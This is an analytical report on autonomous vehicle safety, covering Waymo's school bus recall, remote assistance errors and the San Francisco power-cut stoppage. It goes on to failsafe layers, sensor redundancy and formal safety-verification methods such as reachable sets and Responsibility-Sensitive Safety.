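Waymo had used a similar stopgap in the spring. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by excluding times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the ODD in this way is probably more dependable than a quick software fix, since the car no longer has to respond correctly to the hazard. However, it reduces service and works only for hazards that a forecast or a map can anticipate, which rules out rolling roadblocks.

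### The school bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that students were getting off nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

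Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of its software. A long-standing feature was meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

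Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. Their fix reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software gives staying stopped for a school bus priority over making way for another vehicle.

The Austin school district had also found violations, though its bus drivers had reported none. The district's assistant police chief explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that staff discovered them only when the Atlanta case prompted a check of video from the buses' cameras. In a letter of 20 November, the district listed 19 incidents. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that five of these came in November after software updates, although some of the cars involved may not yet have had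 the fix. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving for four hours each morning and four each evening, when its buses were busiest. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to ask Waymo whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and the company filed it on 10 December. Waymo called the recall voluntary, which is accurate in that NHTSA had not ordered it.

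By then there was already evidence that the problem had continued after the fix. Austin issued Waymo's 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had recorded 23 incidents by late January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta incidents took place before the August release, the error Waymo described in its filing cannot have caused those incidents.

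### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 certainly had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car meeting a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on an undivided road. The bus was on the opposite side, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to remote assistance, the staff who answer such queries from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

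The software had stopped correctly, but the assistant who was supposed to catch its mistakes wrongly told it there was no active school bus to wait for. Changing how the car ranks school buses against other priority vehicles would therefore not have helped. A better safeguard might be to keep the car stopped whenever its own detection of the lights or stop arm conflicts with the assistant's answer, at least until a second person has checked.

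Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. That somewhat supports Waymo's argument that human drivers are no better around school buses. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it is "confident" they outperform people. It could well be right, but we can't tell from a handful of videos without the number of encounters and a comparable count for human drivers.

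### What the November query found

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), based on the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified took place after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

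That finding is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and another 30 in the next 38 weeks of school. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from about 2.2 to 0.8. Waymo's fleet also grew during that time. The fix did not remove all of the danger, but it may have removed most of it or very little, and nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell which.

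Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* reports that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and would welcome more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies can keep updating. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately. Waymo has reported no collisions from the behaviour that led to the recall.

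### What to test before the next release

Engineers use regression tests to check that a software change has not broken something that used to work. They rerun a library of old situations, usually in simulation, and add new ones as they find errors. Repeating the exact crash is a start, but software that passes that test may still fail if a bus brakes half a second later. The table lists what a more useful test might vary in each case. The last column is inferred from the incidents and does not come from the companies.

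| Recall | What went wrong | What a test could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | The car expected a driver in a turn lane to turn | The oncoming car's speed and direction, including illegal moves |
| Cruise, articulated bus | The car relied on the predicted path of a hidden front section | When the front disappears and when the bus brakes |
| Waymo, towed truck | The car misjudged how a towed vehicle would move | The towed vehicle's type and angle |
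| Zoox, side approach | The car misjudged a vehicle approaching slowly at right angles | Whether, when and where the vehicle stops |
| Waymo, school bus | The car treated waiting as obstruction | How long the bus stays, its position, and wrong answers from remote staff |
| Waymo, police officer | The car moved off when it lost sight of the officer | How long the officer is hidden and what else is out of view |
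| Waymo, closed lanes | The car missed the closure or gave it too little priority | Cone spacing, signs and competing hazards |

Several of these errors involve unusual shapes or a driver who breaks an expected pattern, and sampling normal driving is unlikely to capture enough of them. If the left-turn error occurs about once in 120,000 turns, a rough guess from a single crash, a random sample of 10,000 recorded turns has about an 8% chance of including it. Engineers therefore need to construct such cases, for example by altering ordinary recordings so that the other driver does something illegal.

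The school bus and police officer cases also show that a test can end too early. In both, the car could stop correctly and then move off too soon, so it would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. To catch the error, the simulation has to keep running until the bus retracts its arm or the officer waves the car on, with the view blocked for part of the wait.

A developer also has to retest features that nobody has changed. After Waymo changed its prediction method, an older rule about priority vehicles began to produce dangerous behaviour. Engineers who tested only the new predictor's accuracy might have found an improvement and approved the release. To catch the problem, they would have needed to test the predictor and planner together in scenes where either staying put or moving on could seem justified.

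Cars in a fleet are more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes because they run much the same software. One flaw can cause several incidents within hours. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed truck, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day. A robotaxi company therefore needs a quick way to restrict the whole fleet after the first incident, before its engineers have found the cause.

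### Errors that never reach a filing

Companies write their own recall reports and have some freedom in how much to explain. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of a defect. Waymo left it empty in its school bus, flood and construction-zone reports, although it explained the school bus error fairly clearly elsewhere in the form. Waymo used "and/or" in describing the construction-zone failures, so an outsider can't tell how many cars failed to recognise the roadworks and how many recognised them but went in anyway.

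The number of recalled cars is also a poor measure of danger. It rose from 80 in Cruise's left-turn recall to 4,488 in Waymo's closed-lane recall largely because a software recall usually covers every car running the affected version, and Waymo's fleet is far larger. The filings rarely include the number of times the cars met a similar situation safely. Cruise's figure of 123,560 left turns is a useful exception.

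Recall procedures were designed for cars with private owners, who may ignore a notice for years, so the quarterly reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the repair. A robotaxi company can repair its whole fleet before it files the recall, but a 100% completion rate doesn't show whether the cars now drive correctly. In the school bus case, much of the public evidence on whether the fix worked came from cameras that Austin had mounted on its buses to record violations by human drivers.

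Most prediction errors hurt nobody, so they lead to no crash report, citation or complaint. They will reach a recall filing only if the company looks for them by comparing its cars' predictions with what people did.

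## Failsafe layers in vehicles now on the road

Developers assume that some errors will remain after testing, so they build failsafe layers into the car and its supporting operations to limit the harm. Most public information about these layers comes from the companies, which describe their designs fairly openly but seldom publish how often the layers activate or fail.

| Layer | What triggers it | Errors it can catch |
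|---|---|---|
| Cautious speed near hidden areas | A blocked view | None directly, but it leaves time to respond to someone the sensors could not see |
| Independent collision check | A planned path that would hit something or break a physical limit | Bad plans, and missed objects if the check has its own perception |
| Conventional emergency braking | An obstacle close ahead | Late or missing braking |
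| Backup sensors, computers and brakes | A failed part | Hardware faults |
| Reduced-speed mode | Partial loss of sensing, or poor conditions | Shortened sensor range, if the system detects it |
| Pulling over or stopping in lane | A fault or a situation the car cannot handle | Problems the system has already detected |
| Remote assistance | A question from the car | Uncertainty the system has already detected |
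| Withdrawal from part of the ODD | A decision by the company, often after an incident or a warning | Errors tied to known places or conditions |

Backup hardware, pulling over and remote assistance help only once the system has detected a problem. If the software confidently but wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, only a cautious speed, an independent check and emergency braking can still protect her.

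### Slowing down before anyone appears

Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive planners, which respond to a problem after detecting it, from proactive ones, which prepare for it beforehand. Suppose a car in the next lane might cut in. A reactive planner brakes only once the cut-in begins. A proactive planner works out a response to each outcome and chooses a path for the next moment or so that keeps both responses available. It commits to one only when the other driver's intention becomes clear. In the research Zheng and colleagues reviewed, engineers mostly use reactive planning for the car's own faults, but increasingly use proactive planning for other people's choices.

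A gap between parked vans calls for the same kind of preparation. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² can stop before a gap 12 metres ahead from about 25 mph, but if the gap is 6 metres ahead, it can do so only from about 16 mph. The distance keeps shrinking as the car approaches, so a car that always had to be able to stop for anyone who might emerge would have to creep past every van. Developers avoid this by assuming some limit on how suddenly a person might emerge, and the car may not stop in time if someone exceeds that limit.

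On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph and that the child had minor injuries. Waymo estimated, using its model of an attentive human driver, that a person would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

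Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that such models begin when the child becomes visible, and so leave out whether the car should already have been more cautious. The braking formula supports his objection: a car braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph. The speeds are rounded and a slower car would have met the child at a slightly different point, but driving 1 or 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision. Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted better than a person would have, the car may have been going too fast for a school at drop-off time.

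### A simple checker for a complex planner

A planner built from large neural networks is too complex for engineers to verify in every situation. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Several developers therefore add a second piece of software that only checks whether the planner's proposed path would hit something, demand more grip than the tyres have or break a rule. This is much easier than working out how to get through a junction.

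Many times a second, the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the checker compares it with the objects and limits in its data. If the path passes, the controller carries it out. Otherwise, the checker blocks it, and the car brakes or follows a path the checker approved earlier. A small checker with a few explicit rules is easier to test thoroughly than the planner, and engineers can leave it unchanged while they retrain the planner every few weeks.

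How much a checker can catch depends on where it gets its information about the road. NVIDIA describes an older design, the Safety Force Field, which can run on top of any driving software and block actions that would create or worsen a dangerous situation. Because it relies on the vehicle's existing perception, it can stop a planner from steering towards a detected pedestrian, but it won't block a path into a pedestrian that perception has missed.

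Zoox avoids part of this problem. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a reprint of the company's own text, the collision check uses its own perception and algorithms and can intervene against the main system. *Senior Software Engineer*, a Zoox job notice, says the check processes raw sensor data with a mixture of deep learning and simpler geometric methods to look for near-collisions along the intended path. A geometric method can detect a solid object in the way without classifying it, which would have been valuable in Tempe, where the labels kept changing. But the check uses the vehicle's ordinary sensors, so a van that hides a child from the main system will usually hide the child from the check too.

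Waymo's cars also have a separate validation layer, which the company describes as independent and as a "hard backstop". It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. However, this layer is itself AI-based. According to Waymo's 2025 account of the design, a single component, the World Decoder, predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's path and produces signals for validating that path. If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, it could repeat the decoder's misjudgment of a pedestrian. Waymo has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much the layer relies on them.

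The overlap matters more than the quality of the checker. To use invented numbers, suppose the planner misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and the checker misses 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 time in 10 million.

If a tenth of the planner's misses have a cause that also blinds the checker, perhaps low sun shining into a camera they share, these shared misses alone occur once in 100,000 hazards. The planner and checker then fail together about 100 times as often as first calculated. Halving the shared misses would nearly halve that rate, while making the checker ten times better at catching the planner's other misses would reduce it by less than 1%.

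Engineers can't remove all of the overlap between a checker and the planner. The checker also has to forecast how people will move, even if it only assumes they will keep moving as they are, and neither system can determine what someone at the kerb intends to do.

Conventional emergency braking is the oldest independent check, and millions of ordinary cars have it. It typically monitors a narrow area ahead and brakes only when a collision is close, so it can't help much with a car crossing from the side. The developer of an automated car can keep it and decide which system's brake command takes priority, a problem Uber and Volvo left unsolved, or remove it and show that the replacement is at least as good.

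### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The debate over which sensors to use is partly about whether different sensors will miss the same things. Tesla relies on cameras, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that adding lidar and radar can make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras the software has to choose which reading to use. Waymo uses all three. Lidar measures shapes precisely, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust.

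Waymo's 200 million miles show that cars with cameras, lidar and radar can drive at scale. Waymo says the miles also make clear whether cameras alone are enough, but it has no camera-only fleet for comparison, so they can't show that cameras would be insufficient.

Disagreement between sensors is a real problem, as Musk says, but removing the lidar does not correct the cameras' mistakes. If the cameras miss a dark lorry at night and the lidar detects it, the disagreement is the car's only warning. If the lidar instead returns a false echo from spray, the disagreement may make the car brake unnecessarily. A camera-only design has fewer conflicts but loses some of those warnings, so it could be a good choice only if the cameras very rarely miss anything important.

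Different sensors tend to fail for different reasons. Glare can blind two neighbouring cameras at once, whereas lidar supplies its own light, though thick fog weakens both. The benefit of using several sensors also depends on how the software uses their data. Waymo's main model fuses camera, lidar and radar data in one encoder, which probably gives a better picture than any sensor alone. However, a gap in that encoder's training data can affect the fused result regardless of the number of sensors.

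Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) proposed keeping the streams apart by building two completely separate self-driving systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, said this would make the car safer and let the company deploy it sooner. The time saving would come from testing the systems separately. With the invented miss rates above, that would take only about 30,000 hazards for one system and 3,000 for the other. Directly demonstrating a joint miss rate of 1 in 10 million with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hazards with no joint miss. But a developer may multiply the two separate results only if the misses are independent, and demonstrating that to the same standard would again require a very large test.

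More sensors do much less for prediction, which is where Uber's car in Tempe went wrong despite having all three kinds.

### Needless braking

A checker that can overrule the planner can also brake the car when there is no need. Suppose it runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. A million checks take 100,000 seconds, so the car brakes needlessly about every 28 hours. That might be tolerable in one car, but a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would brake needlessly about 430 times a day. To limit each car to one needless braking every 10,000 hours, the checker could raise no more than one false alarm in 360 million checks.

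Engineers can reduce false braking by requiring several alarms in a row before the car brakes. Waiting for the third consecutive alarm takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels 3.6 metres. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, that uses up half of the time the car had to spare. Waiting also prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to, because a false echo that triggers one alarm is often still there a tenth of a second later. Uber's one-second delay was an extreme version of the same remedy. A better compromise is probably to brake gently at the first alarm and harder once later checks confirm it, since the car starts slowing at once and a false alarm surprises the driver behind less.

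Unnecessary hard braking has already led to crashes. Zoox told NHTSA about two that occurred four days apart in April 2024, both involving test cars with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating to overtake ran into the back of the car. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and moved across its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, causing the motorcycle to hit the car.

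Zoox updated its software and reported that neither problem had recurred. Its preliminary view was that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the consequences mild, but it filed a recall in March 2025 because of NHTSA's position. Zoox has a point that needless braking hurts someone only if another vehicle is close behind, but that person is likely to be a motorcyclist who had no say in how sensitive the software was.

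### Continuing after a fault, and where to stop

Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault, and fail-safe if it moves to a safe state instead. A lift can fail safely by stopping, but a car at 60 mph needs working steering and brakes for several more seconds, so some of its parts must be fail-operational. Zoox has duplicate hardware for this, which CleanTechnica says the company tests by deliberately introducing faults on test rigs and in vehicles on a closed course. In Aurora's driverless trucks, each component constantly sends health checks to the others, so that one can report when another fails.

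Some faults allow a car to keep driving. If dirt shortens the range of one sensor, for example, the car may be able to continue at a lower speed. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so a car whose sensing range has also halved still has a larger margin relative to its braking distance. This works only if the system can reliably estimate its remaining range, which is easier with a dirty lens than with a detector that has become unreliable in snow.

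When a self-driving car cannot continue driving, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The preferred manoeuvre is usually to leave traffic. In a letter to US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) gives the example of a truck that requests remote help, gets no response and pulls safely off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that its car would move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop. If there is no shoulder, or the car can no longer steer reliably, it has to stop in its lane.

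Stopping in the lane relies least on equipment that may be damaged, but it leaves the car in the way of traffic. Pulling over needs working perception, a correct map and room at the roadside. According to Waymo's letter, its cars pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not remote staff have confirmed it. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump on a freeway, but it is safe in general only if the car first establishes that nobody is underneath or directly ahead. Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco went badly wrong because the car did not do this.

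### How remote assistance works

When a driverless Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an available staff member with the right training, who looks at the car's camera views and answers the question or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving or waiting in the meantime. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and in most cases the software resolves the question before the person replies. The car can also reject the advice. In February, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026).

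Zoox, Aurora, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility describe similar arrangements, and all say their staff cannot steer or brake the vehicle. Tesla, however, says in its letter that its staff may, as a last resort, take control of a robotaxi that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, but had never used it outside training.

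*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises the delays in these connections, which average about 100 to 300 milliseconds each way. The concern is reasonable for Tesla's remote driving, since a car at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but the delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for a person to confirm whether a road is closed. No company designs remote assistance to prevent an imminent collision, because even a prompt answer would come several seconds too late.

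The report's other criticisms are stronger. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. They also all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet a Waymo car in Austin followed a wrong answer from an assistant and passed a school bus. A car can reject a suggested path that runs into an object it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer, because it requests help when its software is uncertain. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the robotaxi and its assistants need to be safe as a combination. Zoox at least tries to account for this by including assistants' errors and faults in their tools in its estimate of overall risk.

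### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

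The most detailed figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to a state regulator that combines Waymo's data with city records. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

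Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Firefighters heading to the burning substation had to move another, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. City buses were also stuck behind Waymo cars, one for 41 minutes.

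SFMTA admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, and most emergency calls that day were unrelated to the robotaxis. The agency was also arguing for stricter rules. Still, the delay data come from dispatch records that staff made for other purposes, and SFMTA thinks these records undercount the problem because its workers were too busy to report everything.

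Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one confused car, but someone must be free to answer. As a hypothetical example, 20 assistants who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 40 questions a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the latest will wait five minutes for a reply. Staffing for an average day gives little protection against such a surge, because the event that confuses the cars also overloads the assistants, much as glare can blind both a planner and its checker.

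Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Smith noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking one another. Assistants who handle each car separately may find such a blockage hard to clear, because particular cars have to move first.

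Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank urgent problems. The software change should shorten the queue by removing some of the human checks. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage without those checks, though Waymo gave no matching count of near misses. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a hearing in March 2026 but would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per assistant.

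Other mass stoppages have had different causes. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. Investor.bg's *Авария на роботаксита в Китай разкрива по-широките рискове от автономните коли* reports that police blamed a system malfunction. One passenger was stuck among heavy lorries for more than 90 minutes, though nobody was reported hurt. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes how holiday gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July trapped Waymo cars until some ran out of charge. A stopped car's computers and sensors still use power, so a fallback that involves waiting can't last indefinitely.

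Smaller stoppages are more common. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says such a stoppage takes about 20 minutes to clear on average. San Francisco now uses digital boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

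Keeping cars out of an area before trouble starts is easier than removing them afterwards. Zoox's plans allow it to restrict, pause or ground its fleet if an unexpected risk becomes too high, and Waymo has taken its cars off freeways while it works on how they respond to closed lanes. During the power cut, Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., more than three hours after a fire crew first met one of its cars. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., because cars that had stopped taking passengers still had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the same dark junctions. A company could instead set a limit in advance, such as a maximum number of cars waiting for an assistant, and begin withdrawing the fleet when it is reached, while staff can still answer the cars' requests.

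## Proofs that a safe stop stays available

A checker that blocks a dangerous path helps only if the car has a safer option. By the time the checker rejects the path, the car may be too close to an obstacle to stop and have no free lane to swerve into. Some researchers therefore design planners that keep a safe maneuver available at every moment, and prove that the car will always have one if certain assumptions hold.

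A proof is attractive because no test programme could cover every situation. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff count about 10⁸² arrangements of ten nearby vehicles on five lanes, even if each measurement can take only 20 values. Most of these arrangements are irrelevant or nearly identical, so the number overstates the difficulty of testing. Still, testing cannot cover them all, so they check each plan in the car as the situation arises.

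### The argument by induction

Several times a second, the car's ordinary planner proposes a path. A safety layer keeps the first part of it and tries to attach a fallback, which is a path from that point to a safe state, usually a stop. The fallback has to avoid every place where another road user could be at that moment. If the layer finds such a fallback, the car adopts the new plan. Otherwise, the car continues with the plan it verified one cycle earlier, which ends in its own fallback.

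Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, prove by induction that the car always has a safe plan if it switches only to plans it has verified. At the start it is standing still, and its fallback is to stay there. Suppose that at some later cycle it is carrying out a verified plan. It switches to the next proposed plan if it can verify it, and otherwise keeps the old one, which ends in a safe state. Either way it has a verified plan at the next cycle, and the same reasoning applies to every cycle after that.

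For example, a car might verify a plan to drive on past a parked van for half a second and then, if necessary, brake to a stop. If a cyclist then swings out and the planner can't find a new path that ends safely, the car brakes as already planned. The stop is still safe because the earlier check allowed for the cyclist swinging out.

A fallback must also leave the car safe when it ends. A path might avoid every collision for five seconds but leave the car a metre behind a lorry that is about to brake. Pek and Althoff therefore require the car to finish in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their method starts the fallback at the last moment when a safe way out still exists, so that the safety layer interferes with the main planner as little as possible.

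Althoff and Dolan tested an early form of the check on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). Magdici and Althoff later added the emergency manoeuvre that is always available (*Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*). Pek and colleagues also propose storing the last verified fallback in redundant memory so the car can still carry it out if the computer that plans new ones fails.

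### Every position another road user could reach

The induction works only if each check allows for whatever happens next. Pek and colleagues use reachable sets for this, because a single predicted path can't cover every outcome and a list of likely paths may omit the actual one. A road user's reachable set contains every combination of position and speed it could reach by a given time, starting from anywhere within the measurement error and moving within set limits. If the car's own path never overlaps the ground these sets cover, the car can't hit anyone who stays within the limits. The fallback therefore no longer depends on the predictor's probabilities, such as whether a pedestrian has an 8% or 40% chance of crossing.

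However, the sets grow quickly. If a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², its front bumper could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road after one second and a 20-metre stretch after two. After several seconds, the sets of a few vehicles may cover the whole road and leave the self-driving car no path it could verify.

Pek and colleagues limit this growth by checking only the first part of the plan and its fallback, which together last a few seconds. Ordinary prediction is good enough for the rest, because the car will have new measurements before it gets there. They also assume at first that other road users obey the law. In their model, vehicles don't reverse along a lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. When the software detects someone breaking one of these rules, it drops that rule for that road user.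 *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) defines the resulting guarantee as "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users lawfully do. Statistical prediction regions are a less strict alternative, because they contain a road user's true path only with a chosen frequency.

A planner can have a fallback without having this protection. *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Emam and Gerdts, 2025) describes a backup loop that supplies a fallback path whenever the main planner takes too long. This protects against slow computing, but because the loop uses a single motion model for each obstacle, such as constant velocity for a pedestrian, it doesn't protect against a pedestrian who changes course.

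### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving tests with a BMW 7 Series, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. For one test, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the safety layer stopped the car just in front of it. In another test, a vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. When a pedestrian stepped into the lane, the BMW moved into the next lane, passed him and then stopped.

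The vehicle that cut in existed only in the BMW's software, and the pedestrian was a foam figure whose movement the researchers simulated. The tests therefore show mainly that a real car can compute these fallback paths in time, in less than 40 milliseconds, and follow them. They show much less about whether the car would have detected the danger.

Pek and Althoff also estimated how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic. They ran it on recordings of a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times, treating the driver's current control inputs as the proposed plan. On the drive with the most interventions, the layer couldn't verify the plan in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%), and they examined each of these cases by hand.

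| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver failed to find a fallback in a safe situation | 14 | Unjustified |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

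The 18 cases of uncertainty are debatable, because caution makes sense when the car doesn't know what is around it, but nobody was necessarily in danger. That leaves only 29 of the 101 cases with a clear hazard. Most of the unjustified cases seem fixable, though, with right-of-way rules and a better solver. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

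The layer ran more than four times a second, and a rate of 1.6% amounts to roughly 20 seconds of a 23-minute drive. A recording can't show how the traffic behind would have responded to the extra braking.

### A formula for following distance

When one car follows another, it can use a formula instead of searching for a fallback. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced the formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model they developed at Mobileye. RSS expresses several common-sense rules mathematically. A car shouldn't hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

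The distance rule prepares for the worst that a following driver should reasonably expect. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate of up to a_max,brake. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a_accel, and then brakes at a_min,brake or harder. The minimum safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

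d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. As an illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration limit is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The four terms are then

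d_min = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m

If the gap falls below 25.7 metres, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by another induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The car begins with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes too short, it still has just enough road to stop. The car can do this calculation separately for each neighbour and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

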